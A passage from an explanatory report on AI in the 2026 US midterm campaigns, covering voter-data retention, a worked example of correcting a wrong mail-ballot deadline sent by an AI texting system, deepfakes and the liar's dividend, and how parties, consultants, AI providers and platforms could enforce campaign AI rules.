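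The log also links thousands of people's political views to their phone numbers. According to Mitchell, aKillion's system can add each exchange to an individual voter's file and label its sentiment. A leak could reveal a teacher's complaints about her school board or a man's plan to vote against his family's party. Campaigns can learn from conversations without keeping such details under voters' names, for example by using counts of common topics that need not identify anyone. Carroll told Deseret News that Convos shows campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often.

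Keeping the log longer makes complaints easier to investigate but means more data could leak. A reasonable compromise is to delete full conversations, including the vendor's copies, 90 days after the election or at the end of any recount or legal dispute, whichever is later. Until then, the log should identify voters by a code, and only two or three people should be able to match codes to phone numbers. After the deletion, the campaign would still keep opt-outs, proof of consent and error reports without names. The campaign should set the deletion date before it sends the first text, because deleting messages soon after a complaint would look like hiding evidence and might be illegal.

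### Correcting a wrong deadline sent to 600 people

In 2022, texts with misleading voting information reached people in five states. Scott Goodstein, who built the text operation for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, thought the sender might have accidentally matched phone numbers to outdated addresses, according to NBC News' *Text messages with misleading election info hit voters in 5 states*. An AI system can repeat a mistake like this for days.

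Suppose voters in the invented campaign's state have to request a mail ballot by 23 October. The deadline used to be 27 October, and one fixed reply still gives the old date. The system sends that reply to 60 people a day from 12 October, so 600 people have the wrong deadline by the afternoon of 21 October. That afternoon, a voter writes back that the county website gives a different date, and the AI hands the dispute to a staff member.

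The daily review could have caught the error much earlier. About 4.5% of conversations contained it, so a sample of 60 had a 94% chance of including at least one of them on the first day. But if reviewers recognise such an error only 31% of the time, as with the rule-based errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the chance of catching it on any given day is about 57%. A reviewer who thinks the old deadline still applies would miss it every time.

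Once staff know about the error, they take six steps:

1. **Stop the reply.** They replace it with a link to the state's election site. If they can't tell which replies contain the date, they switch off every answer about voting.
2. **Confirm the right date.** Two people check the official site, and one calls the election office.
3. **Find everyone affected.** They search the log for that version of the reply, then search all other replies for the wrong date, in every language. They also check emails and volunteers' scripts based on the same materials.
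4. **Correct the voters.** They text all 600 the same evening: "We gave you a wrong date. You must request your mail ballot by Friday, 23 October, not 27 October." The official link and a phone number follow, with no message about the candidate.
5. **Inform the election office.** They send it the wrong text, the correction, the number of recipients and the counties where they live.
6. **Fix the cause.** They find out why nobody updated the date and add the question to the tests they run before launching a new version.

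The correction should ask voters to confirm that they have read it. If half of the 600 don't, volunteers will have 300 calls to make. At three minutes each, eight people can finish the 15 hours of work in about two hours. Some voters may have opted out of texts after receiving the wrong date. A volunteer may still be able to dial them by hand, but the campaign's lawyer should approve that first.

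Without a log, the campaign would have to text everyone it had talked to since 5 October, nearly 23,000 people, most of whom never saw the wrong date. Some of the 600 who did see it will have passed it on to relatives, and others will call the election office to ask which date is right, so a manager who corrects the 600 quietly to avoid publicity may not keep the error from officials. Officials may also notice an error before the campaign does. In 2024, X changed its Grok chatbot after states complained that it had spread election misinformation (Fernando, 2024, *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*).

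If the campaign had discovered the error on 26 October, 900 people would have received the wrong date, and none of them could still have met the real deadline. The campaign would then have to explain in its correction how they could still vote, for example in person. Voters who miss a deadline can sometimes still vote. Californians who missed the 18 May registration deadline in 2026 could still register at a county elections office, polling place or vote center, according to the California Department of Justice (2026).

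A date that is too early can do as much damage. New York's attorney general warned that wrong registration deadlines from chatbots could convince people it was too late to register, according to Long Island Life & Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*. A campaign that makes this mistake has to tell voters clearly that they still have time.

### When Air Canada blamed its chatbot

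Air Canada's chatbot made a similar error after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. It indicated that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. When Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised that the airline would update it, but Air Canada refused to compensate Moffatt.

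Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

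Rivers's reasoning supports Carroll's position that a campaign is responsible for its AI's answers. It also suggests that adding an official link does not excuse a wrong answer. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

The decision does not bind US campaigns, because it comes from another country and, as Business Law Today notes, not from a court. Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, but a voter buys nothing from a campaign. He also calculated the damages from the difference between two fares, and a lost vote has no price. In most US states, the law on negligent misrepresentation mainly covers financial losses from information supplied in the course of business. A voter who missed a deadline because of a campaign's text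 would therefore probably have no such claim.

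## Protecting voters' trust and answering fakes

A voter who misses a deadline because of a campaign's text may also stop believing what the campaign tells her. Warnings about AI in elections tend to describe both this and much larger losses as a loss of trust. The word "trust" covers at least four things, which don't always change together.

| What the voter trusts | Example | What one campaign's rules could change |
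|---|---|---|
| A message | She believes a text about her polling place | A lot, by keeping messages accurate |
| A candidate | She thinks Jane Smith is honest | Something, by ruling out fakes and disclosing AI |
| The count | She believes officials counted the votes correctly | A little, through what the campaign says about fraud |
| Evidence in general | She believes a real video when she sees one | Almost nothing, unless other campaigns adopt the same rules |

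The last row describes an incentive problem. A campaign that runs a realistic fake keeps any votes it wins, but if the fake makes people doubt real videos, that harms everyone, including candidates who never used AI. So many AI-generated ads ran in 2026 that one campaign choosing to run none would hardly have changed what voters saw.

### Worry about AI

In *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), Marist Poll found that 85% of Americans thought AI-made political content was likely or very likely to spread misleading information about the elections. More than eight in ten supporters of each party agreed. The pollsters interviewed 1,591 adults from 2 to 4 March, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

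Respondents were predicting what AI would do, not saying whether it had misled them or whether they had stopped believing anything. In the same poll, 63% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in an accurate ballot count. Since 85% and 63% add up to 148%, at least 48% of respondents must have both expected AI to spread falsehoods and trusted the count.

Similar forecasts proved inaccurate in 2024. That April, 78% of 1,020 adults expected people to use AI to manipulate social media, create fake information and talk voters out of voting, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024). After the election, PolitiFact reported that the expected avalanche of AI misinformation never came. The falsehoods that spread were mostly text posts, along with videos and images taken out of context. Voters in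 2026 had more reason to worry because they saw many more AI-generated ads, but a poll about worry doesn't measure harm.

The Rainey Center, a think tank, polled 1,010 likely voters from 15 to 18 May. Anchor Change reports that 62% named false or misleading content as their top concern about AI in politics, while 57% called disclosure of AI-generated content very important and another 21% called it somewhat important. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a June survey of 1,000 people, found that 73.7% wanted campaigns to always disclose when they use AI to write or generate messages. But in Harbath's survey of campaign professionals, only 12% of those who used AI for voter-facing content always disclosed it, at most about eight people.

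Voters object most to the uses of AI they can see, such as fake videos of an opponent, according to the AAPC Foundation survey that Greenwood (2026) describes in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*.

It is less clear whether voters act on these objections. A plurality in the Verasight survey said they would penalise candidates who use AI, but that is easy to say when no candidate they like is involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, by Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, tested this with a survey and two experiments in the United States. People disliked deceptive uses of AI most, yet their opinion of the party responsible hardly fell. Campaigns therefore may not be able to rely on voters to punish a rival for a deepfake.

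### Confidence in the count

Confidence in the midterms was low before election day. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected a fair and accurate election, compared with 64% before the 2022 midterms. In October, 45% of registered voters had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the accuracy of the count, down from 50% four years earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026). The two polls asked different groups different questions, so the 55% and 45% don't show a fall between July and October.

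AI is a poor explanation for the change since 2022, because the two parties moved in opposite directions. Confidence fell from 75% to 55% among Democratic voters and rose from 26% to 38% among Republicans. Voters who explained their answers to reporters mostly talked about President Trump. A Democrat in Illinois feared that Republicans would seize ballots, while a Republican in Oklahoma thought Trump would scare officials into behaving. Fakes may have lowered confidence a little among voters in both parties, but these polls can't separate that effect from the much larger one of who holds power.

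The same thing happened after 3 November. The States United Democracy Center and the polling firm YouGov surveyed the same 1,222 people in the last week of October and again between 7 and 16 November. The center's *After the Midterms, More Americans Are Confident in Our Elections* reports that the share who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 47% to 54%. Among Democrats, whose party had just won Congress, it rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence grew from 34% to 39%, but if a third of the panel were Republicans, that increase is only about 20 people. Researchers call the rise in confidence among the winning party's voters the winner effect, and it also appeared among Republicans after Trump's victory in 2024.

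A larger Pew survey reached 10,247 adults between 9 and 15 November, 7,692 of whom said they had voted. Of those voters, 83% said the midterms were run well nationwide and 94% said the same of their own community (Fingerlakes1.com, *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide*, 2026). Even among people who voted for Republican candidates, 81% were confident in the count of their own vote (Van Green, *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, 2026). But 57% of all adults were excited or relieved that Democrats had won (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, *In Wake of Democrats’ Midterm Victory*, 2026), and relief about a result probably leads people to rate the officials who counted the votes more favorably.

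So confidence rose after the election with by far the most AI-generated advertising to date. That rules out a general collapse in confidence, but Democrats might have answered very differently if Republicans had won, and we would have learned no more about AI's effect from those answers.

### Doubting real evidence

Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that he worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake than about people falling for AI-made media. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said that constant vigilance is tiring, and that people may start to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

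Experiments give them some support. In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Few viewers believed it, but the versions that didn't reveal the trick left more people unsure what to think. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, but the evidence for that link is weaker because the researchers only randomly assigned which video people saw, not whether they felt unsure.

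In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned participants about deepfakes and then showed them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real videos and no better at spotting fake ones.

Labels have a similar side effect. In experiments with nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The AAPC Foundation tested AI disclaimers on real and fake video clips, and FiftyPlusOne reports that viewers paid closer attention to the clips with noticeable disclaimers but trusted them significantly less.

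General suspicion is harmful because most material is real. Suppose a voter sees 200 political clips, 10 of them fake, and would otherwise believe them all. If a general warning makes her reject one in ten at random, she avoids one fake but disbelieves 19 real clips. A campaign should therefore never tell voters that they can't trust video any more. It should name the clip that is false, and it shouldn't put a broad AI label on genuine footage just because someone used AI to remove wind noise, unless the law requires one.

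These are short experiments, and the few surveys that repeat the same question over time don't show a collapse. In September, AP-NORC (2026) found that 37% of adults thought it easy to know whether information is true, little changed since 2024. AI-generated ads can't have caused much of this low figure, since it was about as low before most of them existed. But the question could miss some distrust, because someone who has decided that everything is fake might also answer that it is easy. Many voters already had little trust in campaigns. In the same study, 53% said Republican campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts, and 47% said so of Democratic ones.

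### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a politician gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. In August 2024, Trump wrote that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph of the crowd at her rally in Detroit. Journalists at the rally, other footage and a forensics expert confirmed that the photograph was real, according to Tech Brew (2024). The episode shows Trump trying the tactic, but not whether he gained from it.

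In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal involving a politician and then read how he responded. When he called the story misinformation, he either stressed that nobody can know what is true these days or rallied supporters against the opponents behind the story. Both kinds of denial raised support for him across party lines and worked better than silence or an apology.

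Falsely claiming that the story was fake helped the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but helped little or not at all when they had seen it on video. The false claims didn't measurably lower trust in the media generally.

The finding about video may no longer hold. The experiments took place before anyone could make a convincing clip on a phone in a few minutes. A denial that sounded absurd then might sound reasonable to someone who has just watched an AI-generated video of Talarico scribbling in a Bible. Repeating the video experiment with voters who lived through the 2026 campaign would be more useful than another poll about how worried people are.

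### Fabricated evidence of fraud

The first well-known fake about the count in 2026 came in June. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that someone had used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting in California's primary to support claims of fraud, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland. Counties publish such footage so that people can see the count for themselves. Trump had meanwhile claimed without evidence that Democrats were cheating in the count. Haskell (2026) reports in *LA County Registrar responds to Trump's claims on California elections* that the registrar, Dean Logan, described such claims as part of a narrative based on the outcome.

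Powers Gardner and Cleland write that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence for whatever conspiracy theory is popular on election night. In September, an AI-made video showed masked police officers walking around a polling station and watching people vote. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Masked Police Officers Walking Around Polling Station* (2026) found no credible evidence or news report of such an incident. The video is more dangerous than most attack ads because it could keep people from going out to vote.

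On and after election day, though, the best-documented false claims seem to have needed no AI. In Westchester County, New York, a programming glitch stopped scanners from accepting ballots when the polls opened, and posts soon called it proof of Democratic cheating, according to the Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026). Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania* (2026) established that a video supposedly showing a new investigation into registration fraud in the state came from a 2024 press conference.

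Another post, reposted almost 10,000 times, claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, all marked for Democrats. The FBI denied any such raid. The vehicle in one picture carried the name of the bureau's Atlanta office, the ballots in another came from San Francisco, and the account that posted the story described itself as comedy. Nobody reported that the pictures were AI-made. These details come from 央视新闻's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a round-up of debunked rumours by China's state broadcaster. The broadcaster has an interest in covering American disorder, but the round-up repeats checks by American journalists.

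Fact-checkers chose these few cases, so they can't show what share of the falsehoods involved AI. They do suggest that a campaign that prepares only for deepfakes will be unprepared for simpler fakes, such as an old video with a new date. These are easier to make, and AI-detection software won't flag them because they contain no signs of AI.

In one election-day case, some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, received false texts about changed polling places, and election watchdogs could not tell who had sent them or why. A campaign can help its own voters check whether a suspicious text is really from the campaign by publishing on its website every number it texts from, though this won't stop people from sending fakes.

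In the other story, a Texan received a text from a voting reminder service telling "Milton" to vote at a local elementary school. His grandfather Milton had died 16 years earlier, and a post presented the text as evidence that dead people were on the voter rolls. According to 央视新闻, the text was meant for a living man of the same name, in his forties, and went to the wrong phone by mistake. A campaign that texts hundreds of thousands of numbers from an old voter file will make the same mistake many times. It can reduce the damage by leaving names and polling places out of the first message and asking whether it has reached the right person.

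A candidate's comments about a glitch probably matter more for confidence in the count. Representative Mike Lawler, whose seat depended partly on Westchester, told a news conference that there were "no shenanigans", and he and his Democratic opponent both urged people to vote. Lawler also had a practical reason to reassure voters, since those who think the machines are rigged may go home without voting. A campaign can follow his example with a rule that nobody posts or shares a claim of fraud until a staff member has asked the county election office about it, and that the campaign says nothing until the office answers.

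### When someone fakes the candidate

A campaign has to start preparing months before a fake appears. It should record every speech, interview and donor event in full and keep the unedited files, labeled with the time and place, where only two or three people can delete them. If a clip then puts false words into a real speech, the campaign can easily answer it by publishing the same minute from its own recording.

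An opponent can reply that the campaign altered its copy. To guard against that, staff can publish a hash of each file on the evening of the event. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone changes the file. If it still matches in October, the recording is the one they had in May. A hash can't prove that the original recording was complete or genuine. Some cameras and editing programs can also attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits, but platforms often remove it during upload. The best proof of origin is still a recording by somebody else, such as a local reporter, which is what settled the dispute over Harris's crowd.

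None of this helps much against a fake of something that never happened. If an invented recording has the candidate insulting veterans in a private phone call, there is no original to publish. The campaign can only show where she was at the time, ask the other supposed speaker to deny it and pay a forensic expert, who may not be certain. It shouldn't ask a chatbot whether the recording is fake, because in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, between February and August 2026, most chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

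Evidence suggests that campaigns worry too much about spreading a fake by answering it, a fear that often makes them hesitate. In three experiments with 1,718 participants, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick (2020) gave people corrections of false claims they had never heard before. A week later, these people were no more likely to believe the claims than others who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. These results remove the main argument for silence, although the experiments used written claims and a vivid video may be harder to forget.

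Not replying can still be the right choice because a reply takes time and attention from the campaign's other work, as Talarico found when he had to discuss Paxton's ad in an interview. A reasonable policy is to answer at once if the fake concerns how to vote, if reporters are asking about it, or if it is spreading among people who can vote in the race. Otherwise, staff prepare an answer but hold it, and check every few hours how far the fake has spread.

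Suppose the invented statewide campaign discovers, on Saturday 31 October, an audio clip in which its candidate tells donors that she will close a county hospital. About 3,000 people in that county have heard it. One staff member compares the clip with the recording of the donor event, another asks the candidate, and both confirm that she never said it. The campaign then texts its voters in that county, posts in the group where the clip appeared and sends the full recording to the local paper. A statewide press conference would mostly reach people who had never heard the clip, and rebuttals usually fall short because they miss the people who have. Before the 2024 result, Kiowa County Press reported that inflammatory videos could reach millions while the authorities' corrections reached comparatively few people.

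The text should leave out the clip and start with what is true: "Jane Smith will keep the county hospital open. A recording going around is fake. Here is the whole speech." The positive statement matters because exposing a fake doesn't fully undo its effect. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and the confession still influenced many of them despite a clear warning that it was fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, similarly told Axios that bad feelings remain after a viewer has recognised an ad as synthetic.

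If a fake concerns voting, the campaign should tell the election office before it tells the public, because voters of both parties are more likely to accept the office's answer than a campaign's. *County elections officials deploy a tool in the midterms to dispel misinformation* (Tat, 2026) describes Californian officials who answer rumours about the count themselves. The Brennan Center and two other groups published advice for election offices in *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden et al., 2024). A campaign should find out in September whom to call, because the office's main number will be busy on the last weekend before the election.

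### When the footage is real

When a genuine clip embarrasses the candidate, someone on the staff may suggest calling it AI-generated. Schiff and colleagues found that a false denial worked better than an apology, at least for scandals that people had only read about, but their participants never learned that the politician had lied. In a real campaign, the person who filmed the clip usually still has the phone and can show that the clip is real, and coverage then shifts to the lie. People will also be less likely to believe the campaign's next denial, even if it is true.

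No one speaking for the campaign should call anything fake, altered or AI-made until the candidate has said whether it happened and a second person has checked it against the campaign's own recordings or a witness. Until then, the only permitted answer is "We're looking into it." The rule applies to surrogates and to the candidate's personal accounts, where a late-night denial is most likely. It also covers hints such as "You can't believe anything you see now," which is the same false denial in vaguer words and was one of the two versions that worked in the experiments.

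Most embarrassing clips are real but not wholly fair. An opponent may have cut an answer off before the sentence that changes its meaning. The campaign should then say that the clip is real and publish the rest of the answer. If the rest doesn't help, the candidate has to explain what she said or apologise for it.

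## Who can hold a campaign to its own rules

A campaign can easily adopt a rule in May against calling genuine footage fake, but the rule is much harder to keep on the last weekend of October, when the clip is spreading and the person who wrote the rule wants to win as badly as everyone else in the office. Most campaigns also wind down within weeks of election day, so by the time anyone proves a breach, there may be no staff left to discipline or money to pay a penalty.

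A voluntary rule needs someone outside the campaign who can discover a breach, and a penalty that either takes effect before voting ends or falls on someone who will still be in politics afterwards, such as the candidate, a consultant, a vendor or the party. A campaign can make outside scrutiny easier by publishing its rules and the name of the person responsible for them, because opponents and reporters need to know the rules to hold the campaign to them.

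### The parties

A party committee could give its money and help only to candidates who follow a set of AI rules. Neither party is known to have done this in 2026.

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. A DNC official told Axios that Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools. Like any employer, the DNC can enforce this rule by controlling its computers and disciplining staff. But the rule doesn't cover Democratic candidates or the content that voters receive.

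In March 2024 the DNC had tried something more ambitious, asking the five Democratic committees that work on House, Senate, governor, attorney general and state legislative races to sign a four-page agreement. The draft would have barred campaigns from using AI to create misleading content, "Period," and required a real person to approve AI-generated content. It also required that voters always know when they were talking to a bot, which Carroll's list does not.

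Nobody signed the pledge. According to *Democrats wanted an agreement on using artificial intelligence. It went nowhere*, an Associated Press report republished by Florida Politics, officials feared that it would restrict how they could use AI and put off AI industry donors. Some also resented having only a few days to decide. The committees were on the same side and had no reason to fear that the others would exploit their restraint, but they still could not agree on fairly mild rules.

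There is no known Republican equivalent. The Republican National Committee did not answer the Associated Press's questions about its AI guidelines in 2024. By spring 2026 the party's Senate committee had made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads against Democrats. Mike Collins defended his deepfake of Jon Ossoff by telling Axios that his team was "doing it just like the White House". A party committee that runs deepfakes itself is unlikely to punish a candidate for doing the same.

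### The consultants' code

Consultants usually come back for the next election, so a penalty can still hurt them after a client's campaign has closed. The board of the AAPC, the consultants' trade association, is evenly divided between the parties, but it voted unanimously in 2023 to condemn deepfakes. The association said it had more than 1,600 members at the time (AAPC, 2023), and members must sign its code of ethics every year.

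The AAPC's 2023 policy statement covers synthetic video, stills or audio of a real person that is nearly realistic and meant to lead voters to deceptive conclusions about a candidate, party or issue. A disclaimer does not excuse a violation, so the policy is stricter than most state deepfake laws, which generally allow deepfakes that carry the right label. The Republican Senate committee's ad showing an AI-generated James Talarico reading his posts carried the words "AI GENERATED" in small text, according to KEYT. That label would not protect an AAPC member who had worked on the ad. The member would have to argue that the ad deceived nobody because Talarico really wrote the posts.

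The AAPC's *Professional Code of Ethics* also requires members to promise not to support any person or organisation that uses practices the code forbids. Read literally, this pledge requires a member to drop a client who runs a deepfake, even if another firm made it.

Enforcement is weaker. Anyone can complain, but only within 180 days of learning about the conduct, and the complaint must name the provision the member broke. The AAPC describes itself as "not an investigative body", so the person complaining has to supply most of the evidence. The penalties range from a reprimand to expulsion, and an expelled consultant can still work for campaigns. The deadline does suit elections well, because someone who saw a deepfake on 31 October 2026 could complain until 29 April 2027.

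The AAPC does not appear to have publicly disciplined anyone over an AI-generated ad in 2026. It keeps its proceedings confidential and announces results only when it chooses, so it may have disciplined someone privately, but then the consultant's next client would get no warning.

Many AI-generated ads fell short of the standards consultants say they hold. In an AAPC survey that FiftyPlusOne described in June 2026, 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI without disclosing it. With disclosure, the shares rose to 68%, 56% and 41%. Yet nearly three quarters of the AI-generated ads found by October 2026 had no AI label. A minority of consultants could have made most of them, or some consultants may have made them despite their own views because a client wanted them.

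### The ad industry's principles

*The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), a column published in Campaigns & Elections three weeks before the midterms, recommends another system of self-regulation. In it, Divya Sridhar promotes the political advertising principles of the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, as a common baseline for campaigns that face different laws in every state. Sridhar is a vice president of BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that monitors compliance with those principles.

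The Digital Advertising Alliance's *Application of the Self-Regulatory Principles of Transparency & Accountability to Political Advertising* (2018) deals with who paid for an ad and does not mention AI. It applies to paid online ads that unmistakably urge people to vote for or against a candidate for federal or statewide office. Each ad should carry a notice that it is political, such as a purple icon, with a link to the sponsor's name, contact details and campaign finance records.

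Sridhar writes that the principles can help companies identify a core of shared requirements, including disclosure and provenance (a record of where content came from). But neither the principles nor the monitor's own guidance, Engle, Sridhar and Mbayu's *How to Ensure Transparency in Political Advertising* (2025), requires disclosure of AI. Bruce Blakeman's ad with the fake Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani never mentioned AI, yet its payment notice would satisfy what the principles require on the face of an ad. The principles do not cover text messages or unpaid posts.

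BBB National Programs looks for breaches by reviewing ads and taking complaints, including from opposing candidates. It asks the advertiser to fix the problem, publishes its findings and can refer uncorrected violations to the government. In April 2020, almost two years after the principles came out, its *Advertising Self-Regulation Reaches the 2020 Election Cycle* reported on 348 political ads. Of these, 89% carried some kind of notice and 81% gave some of the required information about the sponsor, but no advertiser complied fully.

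In 2026, a referral about a federal ad would have gone to an FEC that lacked a quorum. BBB National Programs does not appear to have published any action against a campaign over AI that year, and the principles contained no AI rule for it to enforce. The principles can still help indirectly, because the target of a fake needs to know who paid for it before complaining to anyone. Sridhar presents self-regulation as a complement to the law.

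### The AI companies

AI companies are best placed to notice a breach, because a campaign's requests pass through their systems. They can also cut off the campaign's access in the middle of a race.

OpenAI has the strictest rules. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to use its products for internal memos, research summaries and speeches that a person will deliver. It prohibits using them to create campaign emails and texts, choose which voter gets which message, or build chatbots that talk to voters. The ban on messages tailored to individual voters or voter segments applies even if a person reviews them first.

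OpenAI's policy would therefore bar the invented statewide campaign from using its models to run the text conversations, unless OpenAI granted a special exception. It would also bar staff from drafting the fundraising email with ChatGPT, even though an editor reads it. Most of the campaign professionals in Harbath's survey used AI for drafting, and ChatGPT was popular in both parties, so some of them were probably breaking OpenAI's rules.

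OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warns that users who break its rules may lose access, though they can appeal. OpenAI suspended two candidates' chatbots before the 2024 election but does not appear to have announced any action against a US campaign in 2026. Hillary Lehr, chief executive of the vendor Quiller, has advised against building a political content programme around ChatGPT, in part because it could shut down "in the middle of crunch time" (Campaigns & Elections' *The Ethics of AI in Political Creative*). The risk is real, though Lehr's firm sells to campaigns and she gains if they take her advice.

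In 2024 Anthropic prohibited using its AI to promote candidates or solicit votes or contributions. It later dropped the blanket ban because users had complained that it blocked legitimate research, civic education and political writing. The *Usage policy update* limits the prohibition to uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve voter and campaign targeting.

In April 2026 Anthropic tested two models with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and it counted creating campaign content as legitimate. One model responded appropriately every time and the other 99.8% of the time. The test shows the models can tell a request for election misinformation from a request for a campaign leaflet. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle a texting system in which every request looks harmless but the campaign has chosen its targets from the voter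 file.

Google's rules focus on deception. They prohibit deceptive claims about democratic processes, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), and Google says on its page about enforcing the policy that it uses both automated detection and human review. Because providers' rules differ, a forbidden use can become permitted, or a permitted one forbidden, when a vendor switches to another company's model. A campaign that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers has no provider monitoring its use.

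Some limits are built into AI tools and apply even if nobody catches a violation. By October 2026, OpenAI's tools produced cartoons instead of realistic pictures when users asked for images of election interference or images that might discourage voting. The company also adds invisible watermarks to its images and has previewed a public tool for detecting them, which could let a reporter find out where a fake came from.

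### Platforms and broadcasters

Online platforms can reject an ad within hours, but they depend heavily on advertisers to disclose their use of AI. The Verge Today (2024) reported that Meta required advertisers to disclose AI-altered political ads in 2024 and blocked new political ads in the last week of that campaign. Google introduced a disclosure rule for altered election ads in late 2023. X has a general rule against deceptive media but does not appear to have a separate rule requiring AI labels on political ads.

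None of the three appears to have published a count of the political ads it rejected in 2026 for missing AI disclosures. A freeze on all new ads in the final week is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a video is fake, but it doesn't stop anyone from posting the same video without paying. Richardson notes that a candidate can ask YouTube to remove AI imagery of her in unpaid videos.

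The AAPC also encourages media companies to refuse ads that contain deepfakes. Broadcast stations can refuse such an ad from an outside group, but federal law generally bars them from censoring an ad by a legally qualified candidate. If the opponent's own campaign bought the time for the hospital video, a station would have little choice but to air it.

### Clauses for vendor contracts

A contract is the only one of these tools that a campaign can write for itself and take to court. These clauses matter most:

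- The campaign's AI rules form part of the contract and bind subcontractors too.
- The vendor names the AI model and its provider, confirms in writing that the provider allows this use, and gives notice before switching.
- The vendor has a backup, such as fixed replies, in case the provider suspends the account.
- Nobody clones a person's voice or likeness without that person's written consent.
- The campaign can read every log and switch the system off at any hour.
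- The vendor reports a wrong answer about voting within an hour of finding it, and pays for the correction if it caused the error.
- The vendor can refuse work that breaks the rules and still collect payment for what it has finished.
- The campaign holds back part of the final payment until the vendor confirms that it has deleted the voter data.
- A named person can enforce the contract after the campaign closes.

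Most of these clauses restrain the vendor, so the campaign could still waive its own rules when it is losing. A vendor that depends on the campaign for income would find it hard to object, though the right to refuse work makes objecting easier. Contracts are private, so there is no way to know how many campaigns had such clauses in 2026, but many consultants had clients who never asked about their use of AI.

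### Why breaking the rule can pay

Even with all these possible enforcers, a campaign may expect to gain by breaking its rules. Suppose two campaigns have promised not to run realistic fakes of each other. If one runs a fake, it gains two points and the target loses two. If both do, the votes cancel out, but the money and time spent on fakes and rebuttals leave each campaign the equivalent of a point worse off.

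| | B keeps the rule | B runs a fake |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B +2 |
| A runs a fake | A +2, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

If B keeps the rule, A does better by breaking it, getting +2 instead of 0. If B runs a fake, A still does better by running one, getting −1 instead of −2. B faces the same choice, so both run fakes and finish at −1, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

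A large enough penalty can change the outcome. Keeping the rule becomes A's better choice, whatever B does, only if the penalty for breaking it averages more than two points. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone exposes the fake before people vote, the penalty on exposure has to be more than four points. That is a lot to expect from bad publicity, since Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke found that deceptive AI use hardly lowered people's opinion of the party responsible.

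The two points are invented, and nobody has measured how many votes a deepfake wins. If fakes win no votes or put voters off, as some Republican operatives warned Axios, campaigns face no dilemma and should avoid them out of self-interest. But a campaign will still be tempted if it believes that a fake works.

The table also leaves out outside groups. Citizens for Sanity can run a deepfake while the candidate it helps keeps every promise. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren dealt with a similar problem by agreeing that if an outside group ran an ad to help one of them, that candidate would give half the ad's cost to a charity of the other's choice. Outside groups largely stayed off television. Candidates could make the same agreement about deepfakes, but both would have to want it, and a candidate who is far behind may not.

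### Where other pressures work

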